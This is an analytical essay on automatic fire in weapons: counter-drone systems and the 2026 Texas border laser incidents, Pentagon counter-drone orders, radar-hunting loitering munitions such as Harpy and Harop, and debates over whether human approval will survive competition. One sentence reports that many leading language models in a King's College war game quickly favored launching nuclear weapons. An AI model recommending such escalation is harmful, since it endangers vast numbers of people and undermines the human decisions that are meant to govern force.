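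**Interceptor drones.** According to Farrell, small drones that chase and destroy other drones accounted for most of Ukraine's successes against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones until the jets arrived. Most of these interceptors are too slow to catch a jet. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) credits a single model, the Bullet, with shooting down 1,200 Shaheds in a month. The figure deserves some caution because it is good advertising for the manufacturer, General Cherry.

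Even an accurate count would not show whether a person or software chose each target. If an operator picks out a drone on a screen and software steers the interceptor for the last few hundred meters, only the final approach is automatic. An interceptor that patrols an area and attacks any drone it finds also selects its target automatically. Interceptors give a person more time to intervene than guns do. An interceptor flying at 80 m/s toward a drone that approaches at 50 m/s from 10 km away needs 77 seconds to meet it, and an operator with a working radio link could call it off during most of that flight.

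**Lasers and handheld weapons.** The operator of the US Army's LOCUST laser presses a "fire" button. According to its manufacturer, AV, the system then runs automatic checks, including whether the beam is pointing away from protected zones and whether the laser has locked on to a target. If any check fails, the laser does not fire (C4ISRNET, 2026). In Phalanx's automatic mode, by contrast, the computer initiates firing and a person can stop it.

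Ukraine has also used a laser against jet drones, but a presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss serial production, according to Katola. Simpler American equipment includes handheld jammers and computerized rifle sights, which can help a soldier aim but still require the soldier to point the rifle and pull the trigger.

| Weapon | What is automated | Who approves the attack |
|---|---|---|
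| Sky Sentinel turret | Tracking and aiming | Unclear, though an operator monitors it |
| Interceptor drone | The final approach, on models with homing software | Unclear from the published totals |
| LOCUST laser | Safety checks that can block a shot | The operator who presses "fire" |
| Computerized rifle sight | Help with aiming | The soldier who pulls the trigger |

### Two mistakes on the Texas border

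The laser's first known uses against suspected drones inside the continental United States went badly, even though people decided to fire. In February 2026, staff of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, used a laser on loan from the Army against what they took for a Mexican drug cartel's drone. Multiple reports said it was a metallic balloon (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not agreed with the military on how to use such lasers safely, closed the airspace over El Paso. DroneXL (2026) reports that the city's airport shut for about eight hours and 14 flights were canceled.

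About two weeks later, on 25 or 26 February, the military used the same type of laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to CBP (Funk and Toropin, 2026). According to DroneXL, CBP had not told the Pentagon that it was flying there.

None of the checks that AV lists would have prevented the second mistake, because the object was a drone, the laser could lock on to it, and no airliner was nearby. The crew lacked a list of friendly flights. A better camera or classifier would not have made up for that, since the US government and a cartel can buy the same model of drone. An automatic system would probably have made the same mistake unless it received CBP's flight plans, in which case it might have done better than the crew. Unlike the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, this mistake hurt nobody.

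### What the 2026 orders say about automatic fire

A December 2025 Pentagon policy had already given commanders more freedom to act against drones. It allows them to defend beyond an installation's fence and counts unauthorized surveillance as a threat. According to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases, so the conditions for firing may differ between bases.

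Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of 28 September 2026 deals mainly with paperwork. It tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone weapons as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The department's summary, republished in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lists several changes:

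- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- An official who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defense secretary's office.

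Vincent reports that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction made minor changes, removing references to a particular government lawyer and routing completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

These accounts of the orders do not mention automatic fire. According to the September summary, the order leaves existing rules on operational use unchanged, so it does not newly permit commanders to let a weapon choose its targets. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons would still apply. Under that directive, a camera drone hovering outside a base would be hard to call a "time-critical or saturation" attack, even though the December policy may treat it as a threat, so a new weapon meant to fire at such drones automatically would probably need senior review.

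The orders could still make automatic fire more likely by changing what officials have to justify. An official who doubts that a turret is safe now has to refuse in writing and send the refusal to an organization whose job is to speed up counter-drone defenses. Shorter reviews may also leave less time to examine a weapon's automatic mode. Much depends on how officials interpret "material change". A base that wants to switch an approved gun from waiting for an operator to firing automatically should need a new safety review, because the switch removes a check on what the gun shoots at. But the summary gives no examples of material changes, so a hurried official might treat the switch as a change of settings on a weapon that had already passed.

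### Safeguards for airliners

The agreements between US agencies mainly address the danger that counter-drone weapons pose to passing aircraft. After the February incidents, the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at White Sands in New Mexico. C4ISRNET reports that they fired it at the fuselage of a grounded Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds, from the laser's maximum effective range, and found no structural damage. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" with proper controls. The test is good evidence about the beam's effect on an airliner's skin, but it cannot show the effect on a pilot's eyes.

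The April agreement also allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). C4ISRNET notes that the agreement did not appear to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority in the same place.

On 9 November, five departments signed a broader agreement. Under it, the FAA will review proposed counter-drone systems and recommend ways to reduce their risks, and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The review matters for jammers as well as lasers, because jamming can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing airliners. The departments did not publish the text, so outsiders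 cannot tell whether it requires a person to approve each shot.

Closing airspace also makes mistaken identity less likely, since fewer harmless aircraft could be confused with a threat. This works well around a remote border post, but the El Paso closure showed how disruptive it can be around a busy airport.

### An empty target in a crowded sky

An armed drone without a crew is in one way the easiest target to justify for automatic fire, for the same legal and moral reasons as a missile. Even a mistake may destroy only a machine, as it did at Fort Hancock.

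But the absence of a pilot helps only if the system correctly identifies the target as a drone. Mistaking a friendly drone for a hostile one destroys equipment, while mistaking a light aircraft for an attack drone kills people. The first reading is therefore much stronger over Kyiv, where the war has closed the sky to civilian flights, than over an American city. Even over Kyiv it doesn't hold completely, because Ukrainian F-16s hunt the same jet drones with their cannons, and bullets that miss land in or near the city.

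American officials recognize part of this problem. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's commander, said it was focusing on methods with little collateral damage because some battlefield options were "just not well-suited here in the homeland" (U.S. Army, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*). But the next counter-drone demonstration by Northern Command, which coordinates such defenses in the United States, will be its first in an urban area (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*).

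Everyday use is the bigger departure from naval practice. A captain may switch Phalanx to automatic for a few hours in a crisis, but a drone can appear over a base on any night. Suppose an automatic weapon mistakenly shoots at a crewed aircraft once in a million hours. If 500 naval guns each spend 10 hours a year in automatic mode, this happens about once every 200 years. If 100 bases each keep the same weapon in automatic mode all year, it happens almost once a year.

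Commanders could cut that risk by limiting automatic fire to a small space where few crewed aircraft fly, for example below 100 m and within a kilometer of the fence. Medical and police helicopters would still enter it with little warning. When a single slow drone approaches, a person with two minutes to make a phone call can rule out those helicopters before anyone fires, so the case for leaving the weapon on automatic all year is weak. Automatic fire is much easier to justify on a night when dozens of armed drones are approaching and the base has already told every pilot to stay clear.

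## Why do militaries accept attack drones that hunt radars on their own?

Several militaries own Harpy, a drone that can fly into enemy airspace, choose a target and attack it without a person approving that target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes Harpy, developed it in the 1980s to destroy air defense radars. Harpy is an anti-radiation loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area, searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. It is an offensive weapon and may strike 200 km from the people who launched it, so it lacks most of the features that make automatic fire from a ship's gun acceptable.

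### From launch to dive

Before launching Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship, soldiers give it an area to search and a list of the radar signals it may attack. Its maker, IAI, advertises that customers can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

The drone flies to the area by itself, following a preset route or GPS coordinates. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists the manufacturer's figures of 200 km for range and nine hours for endurance. At an assumed 50 m/s, the drone would take 67 minutes to fly 200 km, leaving almost eight hours to search. SIPRI reports that large loitering munitions carry payloads of up to 32 kg.

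Once Harpy is circling, its computer compares each radar signal with the stored list. Published descriptions mention only frequency bands, but a receiver can also measure the time between a radar's pulses. Suppose an entry on the list covers frequencies from 3.10 to 3.20 GHz and pulses 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds apart. An air defense radar at 3.15 GHz with pulses 2.0 milliseconds apart matches, so Harpy may attack it. An airport radar at 2.80 GHz with pulses 1.0 millisecond apart doesn't match. If several radars match, preset rules can determine which one Harpy attacks. The drone then dives steeply, homing in on the signal.

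If the radar switches off, Harpy breaks off the dive and goes back to circling. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese crews defeated radar-seeking missiles by turning their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Harpy overcomes this tactic because, unlike a missile, it can wait for the radar to come back on. The crew can save the radar by leaving it off, but then the radar can't guide missiles at the attacker's aircraft, so the attacker still gets much of what it wanted.

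The drone may also find no target on its list. Watts and Bode report that a newer version, Harpy NG, can then attack a secondary target or crash in an area chosen beforehand. SIPRI reports that most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no suitable target.

### Four minutes or eight hours

An ordinary anti-radiation missile also homes in on a radar without further help, but a crew normally fires it at a radar they have already detected. Scharre, quoted in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), notes that homing missiles have "a very limited ability in time and space to search for targets". A missile that flies 90 km at 333 m/s is in the air for only four and a half minutes.

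A longer search makes the weapon more likely to find something its users did not expect. Suppose a radar they don't know about that matches the list switches on in the area at random about once a day. The chance that this happens is about 0.3 percent during the missile's flight and about 28 percent during an eight-hour search. Friendly forces can also move much farther during the longer search. A truck carrying a friendly radar at 60 km/h covers 4.5 km during the missile's flight and 480 km during the drone's search. The officer who launches Harpy in the morning therefore has to predict what will be in the area that afternoon.

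Distance is a stronger reason than lack of time to leave a person out. An operator needs a radio link to a drone deep in enemy airspace, where the enemy will try to jam the link. Even without jamming, a ground antenna 20 m high has a line of sight to a drone 200 km away only if the drone is above about 1,900 m. Time is usually less of a problem because the drone may circle for hours before it attacks, but some targets appear very briefly. An IAI executive said the company designed a smaller model, Mini Harpy, for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

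### Harop's operator

IAI's Harop, unveiled in 2009, shows that a person can stay in control at long range. It carries a camera, and an operator selects targets through a satellite link while the drone circles, according to Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*. Flight International reports a 23 kg warhead and six hours of endurance, though Watts and Bode list nine hours. The operator can redirect the drone, inspect a target on video and approve the attack, and can still call it off until a few seconds before impact.

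IAI describes Harop as having a human in the loop, but SIPRI reports that the drone also has a fully autonomous mode, which seems to be reserved for attacks on air defenses.

Mini Harpy, which has a 7 kg warhead and a range of 100 km, combines a radar receiver with a camera. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists "Man in the Loop" as a feature for avoiding collateral damage, but IAI also calls the drone "Fully Autonomous" on its product page. Watts and Bode explain that both can be true because the drone can attack by itself when its receiver finds a radar, while an operator guides it when it uses the camera against something that emits no signal.

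### Buyers, imitators and Tacit Rainbow

Israel developed Harpy after successfully using decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles against air defenses in its 1982 war in Lebanon. Harpy first flew in 1989 and entered service around 1990. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought it, and Bode and Watts list Chile as a suspected buyer. When China sent its Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004, the United States objected because it feared the drones would threaten Taiwanese and American forces.

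Taiwan has developed a similar drone, Chien Hsiang, and planned to have 104 by 2025. Some analysts call it a near-copy of Harpy, but its developers say the resemblance is coincidental.

The United States had started work on the same idea before Harpy flew. Its Tacit Rainbow was a small jet-powered missile that bombers and fighters would launch in swarms ahead of an attack. Each missile would fly to a designated position, circle, search for radar signals that matched those in its memory and attack their source. The program, secret until 1986, was expected to cost about $4 billion by 2000, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991).

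The defense secretary canceled the missile in December 1990. The published explanations concern money, management and reliability. *Electronic Warfare* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found the missile unreliable in tests, late and over budget. The Inspector General found that the Air Force had begun full-scale development in 1981 without clearly defining what it needed or estimating whether the missile was worth the cost. A similar German project ended in 1994 after its engineers failed to produce a workable radar seeker.

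Unease about autonomy seems to have mattered more for another American weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which was meant to find and attack vehicles by itself. SIPRI reports that LOCAAS was cancelled in 2007 partly because of its autonomy, and that the Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### Has Harpy ever attacked on its own?

There is no well-documented case of a Harpy choosing and destroying a radar in combat. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no battle. It also claims more than 40 years of operational experience, although the drone first flew only 36 years earlier. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any military has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode.

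The best-known strikes involve Harop. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used it to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region the two countries were fighting over. The targets included air defenses, artillery, a runway and a bus carrying volunteers. An Armenian official said seven people on the bus died. According to SIPRI, operators reportedly approved the strikes. This is plausible at least for the bus and the runway, which emit no radar signal for the drone to follow.

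The evidence from the war of 2020 is harder to interpret. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them toward Armenian air defenses as bait. When the Armenian crews used their radars to track the biplanes, Harops dived on the radars. Video also appears to show a Harop destroying a radar of an S-300, a Soviet-designed long-range missile system. The results would look the same whether an operator selected these radars on a screen or the drones found them on their own. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that outsiders generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorizing a strike.

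### Was "defense only" ever the limit?

Harpy lacks several features of naval point defense but shares two of them, which makes it possible to ask which features matter most.

| Condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Harop with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to an attack already under way | Yes | No | No |
| Protects only its immediate surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Has a narrow signature that a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Not when it uses the camera |
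| Targets objects | Yes | Yes, though they may have crews | Usually |
| A person approves each target | No | No | Yes |

Militaries have accepted automatic fire for attack as well as defense. At least four foreign countries bought Harpy, and the United States spent about nine years trying to build something similar. These militaries probably trusted the radar's signal to identify a valid target. Few things other than a particular model of air defense radar transmit exactly that radar's signal, and such a radar is a military target whenever it is found.

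Mini Harpy supports this explanation most clearly. The drone and its offensive purpose are the same in both modes, but the computer is allowed to choose a target by its radar signal, while an operator has to choose any target seen by camera. A rule that allowed automatic fire only in defense would not explain this difference. LOCAAS also fits the explanation, because recognizing a vehicle by its shape is harder than recognizing a radar by its signal. But LOCAAS was canceled 17 years after Tacit Rainbow, and attitudes to autonomy may have changed by then.

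The small number of such weapons is part of the evidence that militaries are uneasy about them. In 2017, SIPRI found only four models of loitering munition in service that could complete an attack alone, all of them Israeli. Just Security found no reports by July 2026 that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, although the Pentagon had not directly denied it. Under the 2023 directive, such a weapon would need senior review. But some air forces may have passed up Harpy simply because their aircraft already carried anti-radiation missiles. The few existing models may also have been sold in large numbers. The IAI executive quoted by Janes said in 2019 that the company's two earlier systems had sold "thousands of units", without saying how many were Harpys.

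Harop's use of an operator is also limited evidence of unease about autonomous attack, because customers may have wanted the wider range of targets as much as the human control. The camera and operator let the drone attack targets that Harpy cannot find, such as artillery or a radar that is switched off.

The countries that bought Harpy seem to have cared more that it attacks only targets emitting radar signals than whether its purpose was defensive. Their purchases are weaker evidence of what they would do in a war, because a military can own an autonomous weapon for decades without using it autonomously. Navies have been similarly cautious with Phalanx's automatic mode.

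### What a radar signal leaves out

An attack on a radar can also kill the soldiers who operate it. A Patriot crew works in a shelter separate from the radar antenna and might survive a hit on it. In the Soviet-designed SA-8, the crew, radar and missiles share one vehicle, so an attack on the radar is also an attack on the crew. Radar crews are lawful targets, but the dignity objection still applies to them. A crew can make Harpy break off its attack by switching off the radar, but Harpy would not respond to a white flag.

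Many airport radars operate between 2.7 and 2.9 GHz, and some ships navigate with radars at about 3.05 GHz. The invented entry of 3.10 to 3.20 GHz excludes both. But an enemy may reserve some frequencies for wartime, and an attacker who widens the entry to 2.7 to 3.3 GHz to catch them will also include the civilian radars. Pulse timing may still distinguish civilian radars from enemy ones, so a wider band is safer if the computer also checks features other than frequency.

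A radar's signal can reveal its model but not which army operates it. Armenia and Azerbaijan, for example, both had versions of the S-300. In such a war, an attacker has to rely on the boundaries of the drone's search area to protect its own radars.

A radar parked beside a school emits the same signal as one in an empty field, and Harpy has no camera to distinguish the two. The person who launches Harpy can choose an area without towns, but a mobile radar may move to the edge of a village during the search. Bode and Watts argue that searching a larger area or for longer reduces human control. They want limits on both area and duration, and a ban on using autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas.

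An enemy can also fake a radar more easily than an incoming missile, because a suitable transmitter is enough, while faking a missile usually requires flying something fast toward the ship. It could put cheap transmitters in fields to waste the attacker's drones, or put one near a hospital and publicize the deaths if a drone strikes it.

### Drones that choose targets by image

Some newer attack drones reportedly select targets with cameras and image-recognition software. According to Just Security, Russia deployed one, the V2U, in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without contact with an operator, so jamming its radio link would not stop it.

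This description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which had good access to Russian drones but also an interest in portraying them as dangerous. The camera and computer of a captured V2U could show what the drone was able to do, but might not show whether a soldier had already picked the target in a particular attack. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, but the drones had software that could guide them to impact if the radio link failed. From the ground, such a drone may look the same as one that has chosen its own target.

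An earlier case remains unresolved for the same reason. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not attack until an operator told it to. Bode and Watts note that this reply contradicted STM's earlier marketing. The contradiction makes the denial less convincing but does not show what happened in Libya.

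If the reports are right, Russia's V2U has neither a narrow target signature nor a defensive purpose. A military truck can look much like a civilian one, especially from above or under a tarpaulin. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one. A drone flying along a road with 100 civilian trucks and no military ones would have a 39 percent chance of attacking one of them.

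A camera gives a drone's software information that Harpy lacks. In principle, engineers could program the drone to break off its attack if it detects people near the target, or a school beside a radar. But the software would have to recognize people and schools reliably from the air, through smoke and in poor light, which is much harder than matching a radar's frequency.

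## Will the limit hold? The main arguments

Attack weapons that select their own targets, including drones that do so by image, are rare. Whether they stay rare depends on why militaries have mostly limited automatic fire to point defense. Some people think the limit comes from the task itself. Others think the limit is eroding, that it was never about defense, or that militaries will abandon it once an enemy automates.

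### When waiting costs more than a mistake

On the task-based view, commanders accept automatic fire only where delay would bring losses and a mistake would do little harm. A missile two kilometers from a ship meets both conditions, while a truck on a road usually meets neither. The limit should therefore last, because it comes from the weapon's task rather than from a policy that someone could rewrite.

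People who disagree about much else see autonomy as less of a problem in similar tasks. Horowitz, who wants the US military to adopt more autonomy, says autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well on a "cleaner" battlefield. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against removing people from lethal decisions but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control because the systems work within tight limits, they target munitions, and a person can override them.

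History also supports this view. In the decades after Phalanx entered service, dozens of countries adopted automatic air defenses, while attack weapons that choose their own targets remained rare.

A simple comparison captures the reasoning. Let *d* be the added chance of failure if the weapon waits for approval, and *L* the loss that follows from failure. Let *e* be the chance that the computer has picked a wrong target, *c* the share of those errors that a person would catch, and *M* the harm from a mistaken shot. Automatic fire makes sense when

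$$d\,L > c\,e\,M$$

Suppose that waiting for approval adds a 60 percent chance that a missile hits a ship and kills 30 sailors. Waiting then adds 18 expected deaths. If the computer is wrong once in 100 times, a hurried operator catches a tenth of the errors, and each mistake kills two people, waiting prevents only 0.002 expected deaths, so the ship should fire without approval. Now suppose that a drone is hunting military trucks. Waiting gives a truck a 10 percent chance to escape, and each escape leads to half a death on average later in the war, so waiting adds 0.05 expected deaths. If the software is wrong once in 20 times, an operator with a good picture catches 80 percent of the errors, and each mistake kills a family of four, waiting prevents 0.16 expected deaths, so the drone should wait.

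The best reply is that the same reasoning may support automatic attack once the numbers change. If jamming cuts the radio link so often that waiting for approval wastes half of the attacks, *d* rises to 0.5 and the left side to 0.25, and the same commander should now let the drone choose. Horowitz makes this case for a war in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have no reliable communications. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. For most of those decades, software could not reliably recognize a truck, so militaries may have wanted automatic attack but lacked the means.

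The task-based view would be weaker if a military routinely let weapons attack vehicles or people without human approval when it had time to decide and a working link to the weapons. A single drone that attacked after losing its link would not be enough evidence, because waiting for approval would have meant losing the chance to attack.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the limit is already eroding. They worry less about a sudden decision to automate attack than about gradual change. Each new air defense system automates a few more tasks, and militaries come to see the operator's smaller role as normal. Bode and Watts call this an emerging norm, a shared and often unspoken idea of what is appropriate. If governments later write a treaty that requires human control, they may define control as whatever their air defense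 crews already do.

Bode and Watts draw their evidence from their catalog of 28 air defense systems and from case studies of airliners and military jets that air defenses shot down. For each system in the catalog, they collected public material from manufacturers, defense ministries, research institutes and the press, recorded the automated functions and followed upgrades over time. Where they could, they also noted how fast the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can track and engage at once, as rough indicators of how little an operator can do.

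Several close-in systems in the catalog, including Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. Russia's S-400, a long-range missile system, reportedly responds in 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator who took 15 seconds to review each of 36 targets would need nine minutes.

But a short response time doesn't necessarily mean less control. If a missile is 89 seconds away and the system needs 20 seconds to prepare a shot, the operator has at most 69 seconds to think. If an upgrade cuts the preparation to 6 seconds, the operator has up to 83. Response time measures what the machine can do, but only the crew's orders determine whether the operator gets the time saved. Bode and Watts themselves acknowledge this difference between what a system can do and how it is used.

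Showing that human control has eroded requires a comparison with an earlier period when people had more of it. Much of the evidence shows only that control was poor.

| Evidence | Was human control poor? | Had it declined? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Often, in automatic mode with seconds to act | Not shown, since it could fire automatically from the start |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, the crew misread correct data | Not shown |
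| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, the crews trusted false classifications | Yes, early guidance had told crews not to use automatic mode |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, 2020 | Probably | Not shown, since different forces used different systems |

Patriot is the best evidence that the limit erodes, but the trend reversed after the 2003 shootdowns, when the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire on their own.

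The argument about norms is stronger than the case studies, because people do use point defense as a precedent. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the defense ministry in the British parliament, said that a human assessed every target and authorized every release of weapons in British operations. Only Phalanx and a few other defensive systems could acquire targets by themselves, he said, and a human still had to "authorise weapons release". In automatic mode, that can only mean authorizing the gun to fire at whatever meets its criteria. Horowitz also starts with Phalanx when he explains why an attack aircraft could choose its own targets.

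Human control could keep eroding even if automatic fire never spreads. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions and to software that helps staff decide what to attack. A person may approve every target on a computer's list but have too little time or information to reject any, and a count of weapons that fire by themselves would miss this loss of control.

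Navies could test the erosion argument with their own logs. If crews today keep their weapons in automatic mode for no more hours than crews did in the 1990s under similar threats, and reject bad recommendations at least as often, practice has not eroded in the way Bode and Watts fear. The same would be true if governments repeatedly responded to accidents by giving operators more time and information.

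### Judgment before launch

Horowitz denies that defense was ever the real limit. In his account, the law and US policy require an informed human decision to use force, which a commander can make before the weapon has found its target. Phalanx meets this requirement because people authorize its use and switch its mode, and an attack weapon could meet it in the same way.

Horowitz gives three examples, in rising order of difficulty. In the first, a pilot fires a missile that uses image-recognition software to look for an enemy aircraft, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks the only difference from today's radar-guided missiles is a smarter seeker. In the second, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into a war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers, and they launch missiles when they identify one. The commander remains responsible for the result. The third is an autonomous tank, which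 would meet so many kinds of targets and surroundings that it would probably need close supervision and a narrow mission.

This view fits how militaries already use force. An artillery officer who fires at map coordinates doesn't approve each person or vehicle that the shell will hit. Horowitz explains that the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for a similar reason: it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons, let alone unguided ones, don't have.

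The best reply is that the earlier a commander decides, the less the commander can foresee about what will be attacked. The artillery officer knows where the shell will land, and a pilot who fires a missile has usually identified a target. A commander who sends out ten aircraft with four missiles each has authorized up to 40 attacks on objects that nobody has yet seen. If the software misidentifies a type of airliner as a bomber, all ten aircraft may make the same mistake. Holding the commander responsible afterward might encourage careful planning, but it would not undo the passengers' deaths. Bode and Watts therefore argue that control at the moment of use matters most, and that decisions during design or planning cannot replace it.

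Horowitz would be wrong about the limit if Pentagon reviewers had rejected a lawful, well-tested attack weapon simply because it was not defensive. If reviewers had never found a weapon's level of human judgment inappropriate, the word "appropriate" might not restrict anything. Outsiders can't check either possibility while the Pentagon keeps its reviews private.

### Must the slower side automate too?

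Competition may matter more than any of these principles. If one side's weapons find and attack targets in seconds, an enemy that waits for human approval may lose its weapons before it can use them. In 2019, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that because of missile speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, has made a broader argument about attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he wants more autonomy for armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles because rivals such as China could build the same.

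The pressure to remove human approval grows as the other steps of an attack get faster. Suppose that finding a target, aiming and sending orders take ten minutes, and approval takes 15 seconds. Removing approval would save only about 2 percent of the time. If software cuts the other steps to 15 seconds, approval is half of the total. If it cuts them to 5 seconds, approval is three-quarters. A military can therefore keep human approval in good faith for years and then find that it has become the slowest step.

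Bode and Watts reply that the demand for speed is much like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the stated need for faster reactions has itself created the pressure to use AI. Speed is also useful only against the right target, so an air force gains little by shooting first if it hits its own returning jets.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest evidence against the idea that competition always leads militaries to give up human approval. A missile attack leaves a president only minutes to respond, yet the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that a human must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). But a country with missile submarines at sea can wait out an attack and still retaliate, while a ship cannot wait for a missile to hit.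 A human decision may also depend on a machine's advice, and in a recent war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favored launching nuclear weapons.

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre worries about what happens if both sides automate, a danger he calls a "flash war" after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, and the index recovered most of the loss within minutes. A five-second automatic pause at a futures exchange helped stop the fall, but opposing armies have no exchange to impose a pause.

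A flash war would need a chain of automatic responses. Phalanx alone does not create one, because a gun that destroys a missile gives the attacker's computers nothing new to shoot at. Suppose instead that one side's network also fires at the place from which the missile came, and the enemy's network does the same in return. If each shot triggers an average of *r* more shots, and *r* is less than 1, the expected total is

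$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to two shots in all, and with *r* = 0.9 it leads to ten. If *r* is above 1, the exchange grows until one side runs out of weapons or someone stops it. With *r* = 1.5 and ten seconds per round, the tenth round of responses would begin 100 seconds after the first mistake and contain about 58 shots. Requiring an officer to approve each attack on a launch site would break or slow the chain, even if both sides still shot down incoming missiles automatically.

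No flash war is known to have happened. The calculation also leaves out people's ability to switch systems off, though 100 seconds gives officers on the two sides little time to understand what is happening. The concern is therefore a better argument against automatic counterattack than against point defense.

The competition argument would be weaker if a military that kept human approval did as well as a similar enemy that had dropped it. It would also be weaker if rivals agreed to keep people in charge of counterattacks and both sides followed the agreement during a crisis.

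### Do fixed rules and learned models deserve the same trust?

The automatic point defenses that militaries have trusted mostly follow rules that people wrote. Nobody writes down the rule that a learned model follows. During training, a computer adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model's answers fit a set of examples. Militaries could use learned models in point defense as well as in attack. Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, might use AI to tell a decoy from a real missile and to choose which weapon to fire.

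**Testing.** Engineers can test a fixed rule on either side of each threshold. If the minimum target speed is 250 m/s, they can send one target at 249 m/s and another at 251. They also need to test the radar, but they know where the rule's decision changes. A learned model has no such list of thresholds, so engineers rely mainly on large samples. If the model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without an error. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will look for different ones.

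**Unfamiliar inputs.** Consider a camera model that knows three categories: drone, bird and aircraft. Many such models give each category a score *z* and convert the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the camera records a metallic balloon, like the one that border staff reportedly shot at near El Paso. The scores are 2.0 for drone, 0.5 for bird and 0 for aircraft. The formula converts these to 74, 16 and 10 percent, so the model classifies the balloon as a probable drone. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, and "balloon" is not a choice. Engineers can add an "unknown" category or set the weapon not to fire below 95 percent, but a different unfamiliar object may still get a high score.

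Fixed rules also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Patriot's missile criteria did with the British Tornado in 2003. But investigators could see that those criteria were too broad, and engineers could narrow them. When a learned model makes a mistake, engineers can retrain it with new examples, but they then have to check whether retraining has caused errors elsewhere.

**Bounds.** A crew can put fixed limits around a learned model, such as a maximum range, a time limit and a no-fire zone. These restrict where and when the weapon can fire, but not what it targets within them. It is safer to let the model cancel shots but never start them. For example, if a ship's fixed threat test produces 100 false alarms and 10 correct alarms, a model that cancels 80 percent of the false alarms and 2 percent of the correct ones leaves 20 false and, on average, 9.8 correct. If the model fails on unfamiliar objects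 and cancels nothing, the crew still has only the original 100 false alarms.

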